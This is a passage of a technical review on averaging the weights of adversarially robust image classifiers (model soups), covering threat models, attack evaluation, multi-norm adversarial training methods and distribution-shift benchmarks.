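# Averaging the Weights of Robust Image Classifiers to Resist Several Attacks and Natural Shifts

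## Background: adversarial attacks, distribution shifts and averaged weights

A model soup is a single neural network whose weights are an average, or other linear combination, of the weights of several networks with the same architecture. Researchers first used soups to make ordinary image classifiers slightly more accurate, and later to make them more robust. For robustness, they fine-tune (train a little further) several copies of one network, each to withstand a different kind of change to its input, and then combine the copies into one network that withstands several kinds at once. Changing the proportions trades one kind of robustness for another without any more training.

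Such a soup may resist several attacks even though none of the networks whose weights it averages was trained on all of them. It may also adapt to a new kind of image given a few labelled examples. Neither ability would show that it resists an unanticipated attack, though these claims are easy to confuse.

### Attacks and threat models

An image classifier is a function $f(\theta, x)$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The weights $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts to make a loss $\mathcal{L}$ small on labelled images. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class.

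Most experiments on robust soups use CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, or ImageNet, a much larger benchmark described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The commonly used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. The labels of its official test images are not public, so *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), like most work in the field, uses the validation images as the test set.

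An adversarial example is an image that differs very slightly from one the network classifies correctly, but which the network gets wrong. The words "very slightly" need a definition, and the threat model supplies it: the set of changes an attacker may make. In most work on images it is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the budget, in some norm:

$$\Delta_p(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\}.$$

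The $l_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one value, the $l_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $l_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023), the main study of robust soups, sets the ImageNet budgets at 4/255 for $l_\infty$, 4 for $l_2$ and 255 for $l_1$. The $l_\infty$ budget lets an attacker alter every value in the image, but each by no more than four of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file. Under the $l_1$ budget, an attacker could turn 85 black pixels pure white but could then change nothing else. Because these attacks are so different, a defence against one may do little against the other.

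### Adversarial training, and how far to trust a robustness figure

The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a minimum over a maximum. For a training set of images $x$ with labels $y$:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\theta, x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

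The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change that increases the loss most, while the defender chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change, which is the outer minimization. If no change is permitted, the formula reduces to ordinary training, which produces a nominal model.

If the loss really is small at the inner maximum, no permitted attack can succeed. The trouble is that nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. In practice both training and testing rely on projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at or near the original image and repeats a step. For $l_\infty$ the step is

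$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(\theta,x^t),y)\big).$$

Each step computes the direction in which each value of the image would raise the loss, moves every value a distance $\alpha$ that way, and projects the result ($\Pi$) back to the nearest point inside the threat model. Mądry's group ran this from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better maxima. The clustering is decent evidence that PGD is a sensible inner loop for training, but it isn't a proof, and the conjecture depends on running PGD well.

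In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two common reasons why adversarial attacks fail, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant doesn't change its decisions, but can restore the gradient and let the attack work.

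Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. One CIFAR-10 defence had 81.30% accuracy on unperturbed images, 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of PGD, and 40.22% under the full set of attacks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published (non-random) models, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. One defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry's group lost much less accuracy, going from 47.04% to 44.04%.

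Three measures of accuracy follow from all this:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget.
- Union accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every one of several threat models.

Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because an attack can fail on an image even when an adversarial example exists. Adding a stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. The RobustBench leaderboard reflects this by listing each defence's AutoAttack figure beside the best known one, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. Croce and Rebuffi's team mostly attacked their robust soups with 40 steps of the automatic PGD alone, increasing this to 100 steps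 with five restarts for the CIFAR-10 soups of three networks. The full AutoAttack might well give somewhat lower robust accuracy.

Union accuracy can be no higher than the lowest single robust accuracy. Suppose a network resists $l_\infty$ attacks on 60% of images and $l_1$ attacks on 60%. The union accuracy is 60% if these are the same images, but only 20% if they overlap as little as possible. The single robust accuracies therefore don't determine the union accuracy, which joint training (training one network on several threat models at the same time) usually tries to raise.

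### Shifts that no attacker chose

Classifiers also fail on images that nobody tampered with. A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test images that no attacker chose: fog, a blurred lens, a drawing instead of a photograph. Such changes don't fit inside a small ball around the original image, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that a robustness guarantee may require a threat model which natural shift does not imply. Whether resistance to attacks helps here is therefore an empirical question. The studies of robust soups look at it through seven variants of the ImageNet test set:

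- ImageNet-ReaL keeps the validation images and changes the labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new human judgements, allowed several right answers per image, and counted a prediction as correct if it was among them.
- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by following the original procedure as closely as they could.
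- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), has 7,500 real photographs, all selected because they fooled ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.
- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 cartoons and other artistic renditions of objects from 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has sketch-like images for the same categories as the validation set.
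- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies common corruptions to the validation images; *RobustART* (2021) lists 15 types (noise, blur, weather and digital damage), each at five severities.
- Conflict Stimuli, by Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. Shown a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%.

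The test sets vary widely in how far they are from ordinary ImageNet. ImageNet-ReaL uses the same images as ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, the classifiers that Recht's team tested lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, although the new images were meant to be as similar to the old ones as possible. A nominal network that Croce and colleagues trained as a baseline scored 82.64% on ImageNet, 71.42% on V2 and 28.03% on ImageNet-A.

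Some of the labels are also wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also estimated the minimum number of wrong labels in several of the derived sets, using images where two strong and rather different models agree with each other but disagree with the label. They estimated at least 436 wrong labels in V2, 433 in ImageNet-A, 456 in ImageNet-R and 2,861 in ImageNet-Sketch, or roughly 1.5% to 6% of each set. The exact counts are uncertain because the estimate assumes that the two models behave on these sets as they do on ImageNet. Still, a half-point gap between two methods on one of these sets is weak evidence that either is better, though label errors are unlikely to explain a ten-point gap.

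### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

The traditional way to combine $k$ trained networks is an ensemble, which runs every network on the image and averages their scores. A soup instead averages the networks' weights and runs the single resulting network.

$$\text{ensemble: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(\theta_i, x) \qquad\qquad \text{soup: } f\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i,\; x\Big)$$

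The ensemble takes $k$ forward passes per image, while the soup takes one. The two would give the same output if $f$ were linear in its weights, but deep networks are not, and the outputs can differ greatly. For example, suppose $f$ has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and computes $abx$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give $x$, so their ensemble does too, but their average is $(0,0)$, which gives zero for every input.

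Why would anybody expect averaged weights to work, then? The answer in Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, the work that introduced the name, is a shared starting point. Networks that begin from the same pre-trained weights and then train separately for a short while often end up in the same low region of the loss, with no loss barrier (a rise in loss on the straight line between them). For two networks mixed in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, they also derived an approximation to the difference in loss between soup and ensemble:

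$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}_\alpha - \mathcal{L}^{\text{ens}}_\alpha \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2}{d\alpha^2}\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}_\alpha + \beta^2\, \mathbb{E}_x \mathrm{Var}_Y\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right).$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the difference between the two networks' scores, $Y$ is a class drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities, and $\beta$ rescales the scores so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy. The first term favours the soup when the loss curves upwards along the line. The second always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the two networks give images similar scores or when the soup is confident. In their tests the approximation tracked the true difference well, except for networks fine-tuned at a high learning rate, whose weights had moved far from the starting point.

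### The original soups

People who fine-tune a large pre-trained network usually try dozens of settings (learning rate, number of epochs, data augmentation and so on), keep the run with the best validation accuracy, and discard the rest. Wortsman's team kept the other runs too and tried two main ways of combining them. The uniform soup averages the weights of all the runs. The greedy soup starts with the run that is most accurate on held-out data, then goes through the others from most to least accurate, adding each one only if the averaged model's accuracy on that data does not fall. For ImageNet, the held-out data was about 2% of the training set, so the test images were not used to choose the runs.

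The table below shows the results with 72 fine-tuning runs of CLIP, a network pre-trained on pairs of images and text. The second column is an average over V2, A, R, Sketch and ObjectNet, another shifted set.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble of all runs | 81.19% | 50.77% |
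| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The uniform soup did worse than the best single run on ImageNet because a few runs with extreme settings made the average worse. The greedy recipe picked five runs and left those out. Ensembles did better than soups on ImageNet, but soups matched or beat them on the shifted sets and took a fraction of the compute to run. The soups' gain over the best single run was also much larger on the shifted sets (about three points) than on ImageNet (0.65). Unlike soups, ensembles improve calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The soups' gains were smaller when the starting network was pre-trained on a less varied dataset.

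The headline result came from ViT-G, a very large vision transformer. A greedy soup of 14 out of 58 runs reached 90.94% on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the run with the best validation score and 90.88% for the previous record. The recipe from this 2022 work has lasted, although its record has since been beaten. Volkov and colleagues measured 91.33% for a later model, EVA-02, against the original labels, but they left out images that contain no ImageNet object, so the comparison is not exact. If they are right that 12% of the original labels are wrong, a classifier that never repeated one of those errors could score at most about 88%, so differences between scores above 90% partly reflect how often models reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

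### Ingredients with different objectives

All the ingredients of such an ImageNet soup had learned the same task. The settings differed, but each run was trying to classify unperturbed ImageNet images correctly. Croce and colleagues changed exactly this. They took one adversarially trained network and fine-tuned copies of it for other threat models, so that each ingredient minimised a different loss: in the min-max formula above, each had its own $\Delta$. One copy learned to withstand small changes to every pixel, another large changes to a few, and a third went back to unperturbed images. The soup is then

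$$\theta^{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta^{i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1,$$

with mixing weights $w_i$ that somebody has to choose.

The choice is harder than it was for the original soups. The greedy recipe ranks the ingredients by a single score, but here there are several conflicting scores, and the ingredient with the best clean accuracy may be the worst under attack. The mixing weights now set a trade-off, whereas before they averaged out incidental differences between training runs. There is also less reason to expect averaging to work. A shared starting point kept the 2022 runs close together when they all had the same training objective, but copies trained against different attacks may not stay close enough for a network halfway between them to perform well.

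## Robustness to several perturbation norms and the price of joint training

Joint training is the obvious way to make one network resist attacks in several norms, and researchers have developed at least half a dozen versions of it since 2019. These methods work and are the baselines for any robust soup, but they lower clean accuracy and robustness in each single norm, and they often require two or three times the compute.

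### Why robustness in one norm does not carry over

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the usual budgets are 8/255 for $l_\infty$, 0.5 for $l_2$ and 12 for $l_1$. An $l_\infty$ attacker who shifts every value by the full 8/255 reaches a corner of the $l_\infty$ ball. The $l_2$ length of that change is $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, about three and a half times the $l_2$ budget, and its $l_1$ length is about 96, eight times the $l_1$ budget. An attacker who changes a single value by 0.5 stays within the $l_2$ and $l_1$ budgets, but the change is about 16 times the $l_\infty$ budget. None of the three balls contains another, so training a network only on the worst points of one ball leaves out much of what an attacker could do in the others.

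The norm used in training has a large effect on which attacks a network resists. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for one norm at a time. The $l_\infty$ network had 48.1% robust accuracy against $l_\infty$ attacks and 6.3% against $l_1$ attacks. The $l_1$ network had 59.5% against $l_1$ and 22.1% against $l_\infty$. Robustness carried over better to $l_2$, which lies between the two. The $l_\infty$ network had 59.7% robust accuracy against $l_2$ attacks, compared with 68.7% for a network trained on them. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 29.8% robust accuracy against $l_\infty$ attacks had 0.0% against $l_1$ attacks.

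*Auto-ART* (2026) found the same pattern in ten networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. Their worst-case accuracy across norms was on average 23.5 percentage points below their $l_\infty$ accuracy, and the networks trained for $l_\infty$ were consistently weakest against $l_1$ attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the norms can conflict, so the problem is not always just a gap in the training data. Their example is an artificial task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with some high probability and $-y$ otherwise. Each of a further $d$ features is random noise of variance 1 around a mean of $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small number proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. These features are almost useless individually but together predict $y$ well.

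A classifier that relies on $x_0$ withstands small $l_\infty$ changes, but an $l_1$ attacker can use the whole budget to flip $x_0$. A classifier that relies on the sum of the weak features resists that attack but fails when an $l_\infty$ attacker shifts all of them slightly. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for any classifier, with budgets of $2\eta$ for $l_\infty$ and 2 for $l_1$, the average of the two adversarial error rates is at least 1/2, which is no better than always guessing the same class.

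Suppose the $l_1$ attacker reverses $x_0$ in examples of class $+1$, and the $l_\infty$ attacker raises every weak feature by $2\eta$ in examples of class $-1$. The two sets of attacked examples then have the same distribution, so any answer a classifier gives is wrong for one of the two classes.

Such distributions are much simpler than real data, as Tramèr and Boneh warn. When they trained on CIFAR-10 for $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ together (with smaller budgets, 4/255 and about 7.8), the conflict was much milder. Networks trained for each norm separately reached 71.0% and 66.2% respectively, so a single network could have reached at most 66.2% union accuracy if the norms did not interfere. Their best network reached 61.1%. It also classified all its training images correctly, so the shortfall appeared only on new images.

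### Running every attack: MAX, AVG and MSD

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two strategies, now known as MAX and AVG. Both run a separate attack in each norm on every training image. MAX then trains on whichever attacked version has the highest loss, while AVG trains on all of them:

$$\text{MAX: } \max_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}} \max_{\delta \in \Delta_p(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\theta,x+\delta),y\big) \qquad \text{AVG: } \frac{1}{3}\sum_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}} \max_{\delta \in \Delta_p(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\theta,x+\delta),y\big)$$

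MAX directly targets union accuracy, since an attacker who may choose any norm will choose the worst one for the model. AVG targets the average of the three robust accuracies and can leave one of them low. With three norms, both need about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

Both can also produce networks that are less robust than they appear during training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Tramèr and Boneh's networks learned a first layer that outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, and an $l_\infty$ attacker can't raise them above the threshold. An $l_1$ or $l_2$ attacker can, by concentrating the perturbation on a few pixels. But the gradient is zero below the threshold, so gradient-based attacks fail, and the networks looked robust in all three norms during training. Under gradient-free attacks, the MAX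 network had a union accuracy of about 52%.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that separate attacks are short-sighted, because each one explores only its own ball. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) runs a single attack instead. At each step it

1. computes the gradient of the loss once;
2. makes three candidate moves from the current perturbation, one for each norm (all values by the same amount for $l_\infty$, along the gradient for $l_2$, only the few values with the largest gradients for $l_1$);
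3. projects each candidate back into its own ball;
4. keeps the candidate with the highest loss.

The perturbation may therefore move from one ball to another during the attack. Because the three candidates share one gradient computation, MSD takes about twice as much compute as ordinary adversarial training.

Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD on CIFAR-10, against 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. Croce and Hein attacked the published MSD network with stronger methods and measured 41.4%, at a very slightly larger $l_\infty$ budget (8/255 instead of 0.03). When they retrained everything themselves, MSD reached 43.9% and MAX 44.0%, so most of the original twelve-point gap between them was probably due to tuning.

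However, ease of tuning is valuable in itself. In Maini's MNIST experiments, only 10% of the settings tried for MAX exceeded 40% union accuracy, while around 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%.

### Sampling one norm per batch: SAT and E-AT

Running one attack at a time takes less computation than running all three. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), from Madaan, Shin and Hwang in 2021, picks one of the three norms at random for each batch of images and attacks only in that norm. An epoch (one pass over the training images) then takes about as long as it does for a single norm, but the network usually isn't training on the strongest attack available.

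Croce and Hein's extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) goes one step further and drops $l_2$ altogether. Each batch gets either an $l_1$ or an $l_\infty$ attack. When E-AT starts from a network that is already robust in one norm, it picks the norm with probability

$$P(p) = \frac{\mathrm{err}_p}{\mathrm{err}_1 + \mathrm{err}_\infty}, \qquad p \in \{1, \infty\},$$

where $\mathrm{err}_p$ is the running average of the network's error under attacks in that norm. A network with errors of 92% in $l_1$ and 52% in $l_\infty$ would get $l_1$ attacks about 64% of the time at first. Compared with a fair coin, the weighting added at most 0.7 points of union accuracy when Croce and Hein fine-tuned the 18-layer networks. The approach is still in use: *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) samples one norm per batch and trains on $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ only.

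### Are the two extreme norms enough?

Croce and Hein justify leaving out $l_2$ with a theorem from their earlier work. The union of the CIFAR-10 $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ balls does not contain the whole $l_2$ ball, since the largest $l_2$ ball that fits into it has a radius of only 0.22 and the budget is 0.5. But they argue that the relevant set is the convex hull of this union, which consists of all mixtures $t\delta_1 + (1-t)\delta_\infty$ of one permitted $l_1$ change and one permitted $l_\infty$ change, with $t$ between 0 and 1.

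An affine classifier that is robust on both the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls is also robust on their convex hull. Suppose the classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$ and classifies an image correctly by a margin $m$. A change $\delta$ to the image moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$. If no permitted $\delta_1$ or $\delta_\infty$ can move the score by $m$, then no weighted average of the two can either.

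To see how much $l_2$ robustness this brings, note that the most an attacker can move the score is $\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$ in $l_\infty$, $\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$ in $l_1$ and $\varepsilon_2\|w\|_2$ in $l_2$. Robustness in the two extreme norms means that the first two are below $m$. Since $\|w\|_2^2 \le \|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$ for any $w$,

$$\varepsilon_2\|w\|_2 \;<\; \varepsilon_2\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}},$$

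and the $l_2$ attack must fail whenever $\varepsilon_2 \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$. Croce and Hein's exact formula for the radius of the largest $l_2$ ball in the hull differs from this by a tiny correction:

$$r_2 = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_\infty} - \left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_\infty} \right\rfloor.$$

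The correction comes from the hardest case for the classifier, a weight vector $w$ with $\lfloor\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty\rfloor$ equal weights and one smaller weight for the remainder $\alpha$.

At the CIFAR-10 budgets, $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty = 382.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so $r_2 = 12/\sqrt{382.25} \approx 0.614$. Croce and Hein print 0.6178. Either value exceeds the $l_2$ budget of 0.5, so an affine classifier that withstands the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ attacks on an image also withstands the $l_2$ attack.

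At the ImageNet budgets that Croce and Rebuffi's team used for soups, 4/255 for $l_\infty$ and 255 for $l_1$, the convex hull of the two balls contains an $l_2$ ball of radius only 2.0, half the $l_2$ budget of 4. An affine classifier can therefore resist both the $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ attacks and still fail against $l_2$. Suppose it has 16,256 weights of size 1, with all others zero, and a margin of 256. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ attackers can each move its score by at most 255, but an $l_2$ attacker with a budget of 4 can move it by 510. The $l_1$ budget would have to be about 1,020, four times its current size, for the hull to contain the full $l_2$ ball. So at these budgets the argument gives no reason to expect that ingredients or training runs for $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ alone will cover $l_2$. They might in practice, but only an $l_2$ test can establish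 that. Croce and Hein's own ImageNet experiments used an $l_2$ budget of 2, right at the edge of the hull.

For deep networks, this result is a conjecture even when the perturbation budgets satisfy the proof's conditions. A network with rectified linear units is affine within small regions of its input space, but an attack can cross from one region into another, and then the proof no longer applies. Several experiments suggest that the result is still a good approximation.

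In the neatest test, Croce and Hein fine-tuned one network with several pairs of $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ budgets, from (16/255, 6) to (4/255, 24), chosen to keep the radius in the hull at about 0.62 while the radius in the plain union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The resulting networks had similar $l_2$ robustness, though they should have differed a lot if it depended on the union. Croce and Hein also found that MAX and MSD almost never select the $l_2$ attack during training.

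Tramèr and Boneh in effect tested the hull with an attack that splits its budget between two kinds of change. For $l_1$ and $l_\infty$, the changes this attack can make are exactly the convex hull. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 61.1% under the union to 58.0% under the mixed attack, where an affine classifier would have lost nothing. They read this as agreement with the theory, but the agreement is only approximate. The protection does not extend to other kinds of change. When the attack mixed $l_\infty$ noise with small rotations and shifts, accuracy dropped from 65.7% to 56.0%.

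As expected from the geometry, E-AT also does worse when the $l_2$ budget exceeds the hull radius. On MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 and 10, the radius is about 1.7 and the $l_2$ budget is 2. E-AT averaged 56.4% in $l_2$, against 65.7% for SAT, which trains on $l_2$ attacks. On CIFAR-10, *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raised the $l_2$ budget to 1.5, far outside the hull, and E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, against 35.6% for MAX. The $l_2$ budget in this case is 2.4 times the radius, similar to the ImageNet budgets for soups, where it is twice the radius.

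### RAMP

Jiang and Singh found that a network trained for $l_\infty$ robustness lost much of it when fine-tuned for one epoch on $l_1$ attacks, or with E-AT, so they designed their method, RAMP, to preserve that robustness while adding robustness to new attacks.

It first chooses the two norms whose balls have the largest volume, which are $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ at the standard CIFAR-10 budgets. For each batch it runs both attacks and computes the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\max} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{KL}$. The first term is the MAX loss for the two norms. The second applies only to images that the network still classifies correctly under the attack it already resists (say $l_\infty$), and penalises the difference between the network's predicted probabilities under the two attacks, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. This pushes the network to classify both versions of an image correctly,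 which is what union accuracy measures.

When training from scratch, RAMP adds a step that uses ordinary training. In every epoch it makes two copies of the current network and trains one on unperturbed images and the other on attacked images. It then compares how the two copies moved, layer by layer. Where the movements point in opposing directions, it discards the ordinary one. Elsewhere it scales the ordinary movement by the cosine of the angle between them. The new network is

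$$\theta^{(r+1)} = \theta^{(r)} + \beta\, g_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\, g_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \beta = 0.5,$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the filtered movement of the first copy and $g_{\text{adv}}$ the movement of the second. Apart from the filter, this is a soup of one nominal and one adversarial ingredient. Jiang and Singh don't describe it that way, and RAMP repeats the step every epoch, whereas a soup normally averages once at the end. For plain $l_\infty$ training the step raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%, a small gain that came at little extra cost.

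### What the methods achieve and what they cost

The table shows results for the 18-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the standard budgets. All rows but the last come from Croce and Hein. Cost is the time per epoch relative to adversarial training for $l_\infty$ alone.

| Training | Clean | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | $l_1$ | Union | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 1.0 |
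| $l_2$ only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% | 1.0 |
| $l_1$ only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | 1.3 |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 1.1 |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 3.2 |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 2.0 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| RAMP ($\lambda=5$) | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | 2.0 |

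Any kind of joint training beats any single-norm training on union accuracy by at least about 18 points. The differences among the joint methods are small. The top three are within 0.7 points of each other, and repeated runs of the same method vary by about as much. Jiang and Singh tested RAMP with the full AutoAttack, while Croce and Hein used only its two PGD versions, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to RAMP. Perhaps the better argument for RAMP is that, with the weaker penalty $\lambda = 2$, it matched the 44.0% of MAX and had better clean accuracy, 82.1% against 80.4%.

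For every joint method, union accuracy is close to $l_\infty$ accuracy, so most images that a network classifies correctly under $l_\infty$ attacks are also classified correctly under the others. Tramèr and Boneh found the same pattern in their networks, where most images withstood either every attack or none. Robustness to $l_\infty$ attacks therefore limits union accuracy on CIFAR-10. SAT and AVG have lower union accuracy than MAX because they lose more $l_\infty$ robustness, though they keep more clean accuracy and more $l_1$ robustness. The joint methods are largely different points on one trade-off, and anyone who wants a balance between two rows of the table has to train another network.

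The methods differ mainly in compute, and the case for E-AT is stronger at larger scale. On a wider network, WideResNet-28-10, E-AT had a union accuracy of 46.4% at 921 seconds per epoch, while MAX had 47.4% at 2,479 seconds. Jiang and Singh needed about 4.3 hours on a single GPU to fine-tune a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for one epoch with E-AT, compared with 9.7 hours with RAMP and 11.6 with MAX.

### Large networks, ImageNet and recent results

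Joint training from scratch is unnecessary if a robust network already exists. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a very large $l_\infty$ network, WideResNet-70-16, with E-AT for three epochs. Its $l_1$ accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its $l_\infty$ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. The starting network has to be robust in some norm. The same three epochs gave an 18-layer nominal network only 29.8% union accuracy and cut its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6%. Similar short fine-tuning can also turn a network robust in one norm into one robust in another, which is how the networks averaged in a soup are made.

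On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT raised the union accuracy of the ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7%, and that of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 26.7%. Both lost almost five points of clean accuracy. As far as Croce and Hein knew, these were the first ImageNet networks with any reported robustness to several norms.

RAMP improved on both results, reaching 53.3% on CIFAR-10 with the same WideResNet-70-16 and 29.1% on ImageNet with XCiT-S. The size of the ImageNet gain is uncertain because Jiang and Singh measured only 23.4% for their own run of E-AT on that transformer, three points below Croce and Hein's figure. The choice of attacks, test images or training settings therefore shifts the result by about half the apparent difference between the methods.

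Work from 2026 reports further gains, mostly in settings that don't allow a direct comparison with these numbers. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to RAMP and claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two unusual sets of budgets, one with a small $l_\infty$ budget of 2/255 and the other with a large $l_2$ budget of 1.5. At these budgets, RAMP alone had reached 59.1% and 37.1% when trained from scratch. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a mixture of several networks, reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) against 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% against 35.84% on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet. The comparison does not include RAMP, and MSD dates from 2019, so gains of three or four points over it suggest slow progress. Even the best CIFAR-10 network above fails on nearly half the images when the attacker may choose the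 norm.

Certified training aims for a guarantee, whereas all the figures so far are upper bounds. It passes a whole region of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, and counts an image as robust only if the lowest possible score of the right class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) extended this to $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ together, with versions that add the two losses, take the larger one or sample between them, much as AVG, MAX and SAT do. The norms conflict just as sharply here. On CIFAR-10, a network certified for $l_\infty$ had 6.0% certified accuracy in $l_2$, and one certified for $l_2$ had 0% in $l_\infty$.

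## When the weights of two classifiers can be averaged

Joint training must be repeated for every new balance between the norms. Averaging the weights of finished networks would avoid this retraining, but for most pairs of networks the result is useless. Two classifiers that each label more than three quarters of ImageNet correctly can average to one that does hardly better than guessing. The pairs that average well have shared much of their training or nearly all of their weights.

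### The loss barrier

The straight line between two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ consists of the networks

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

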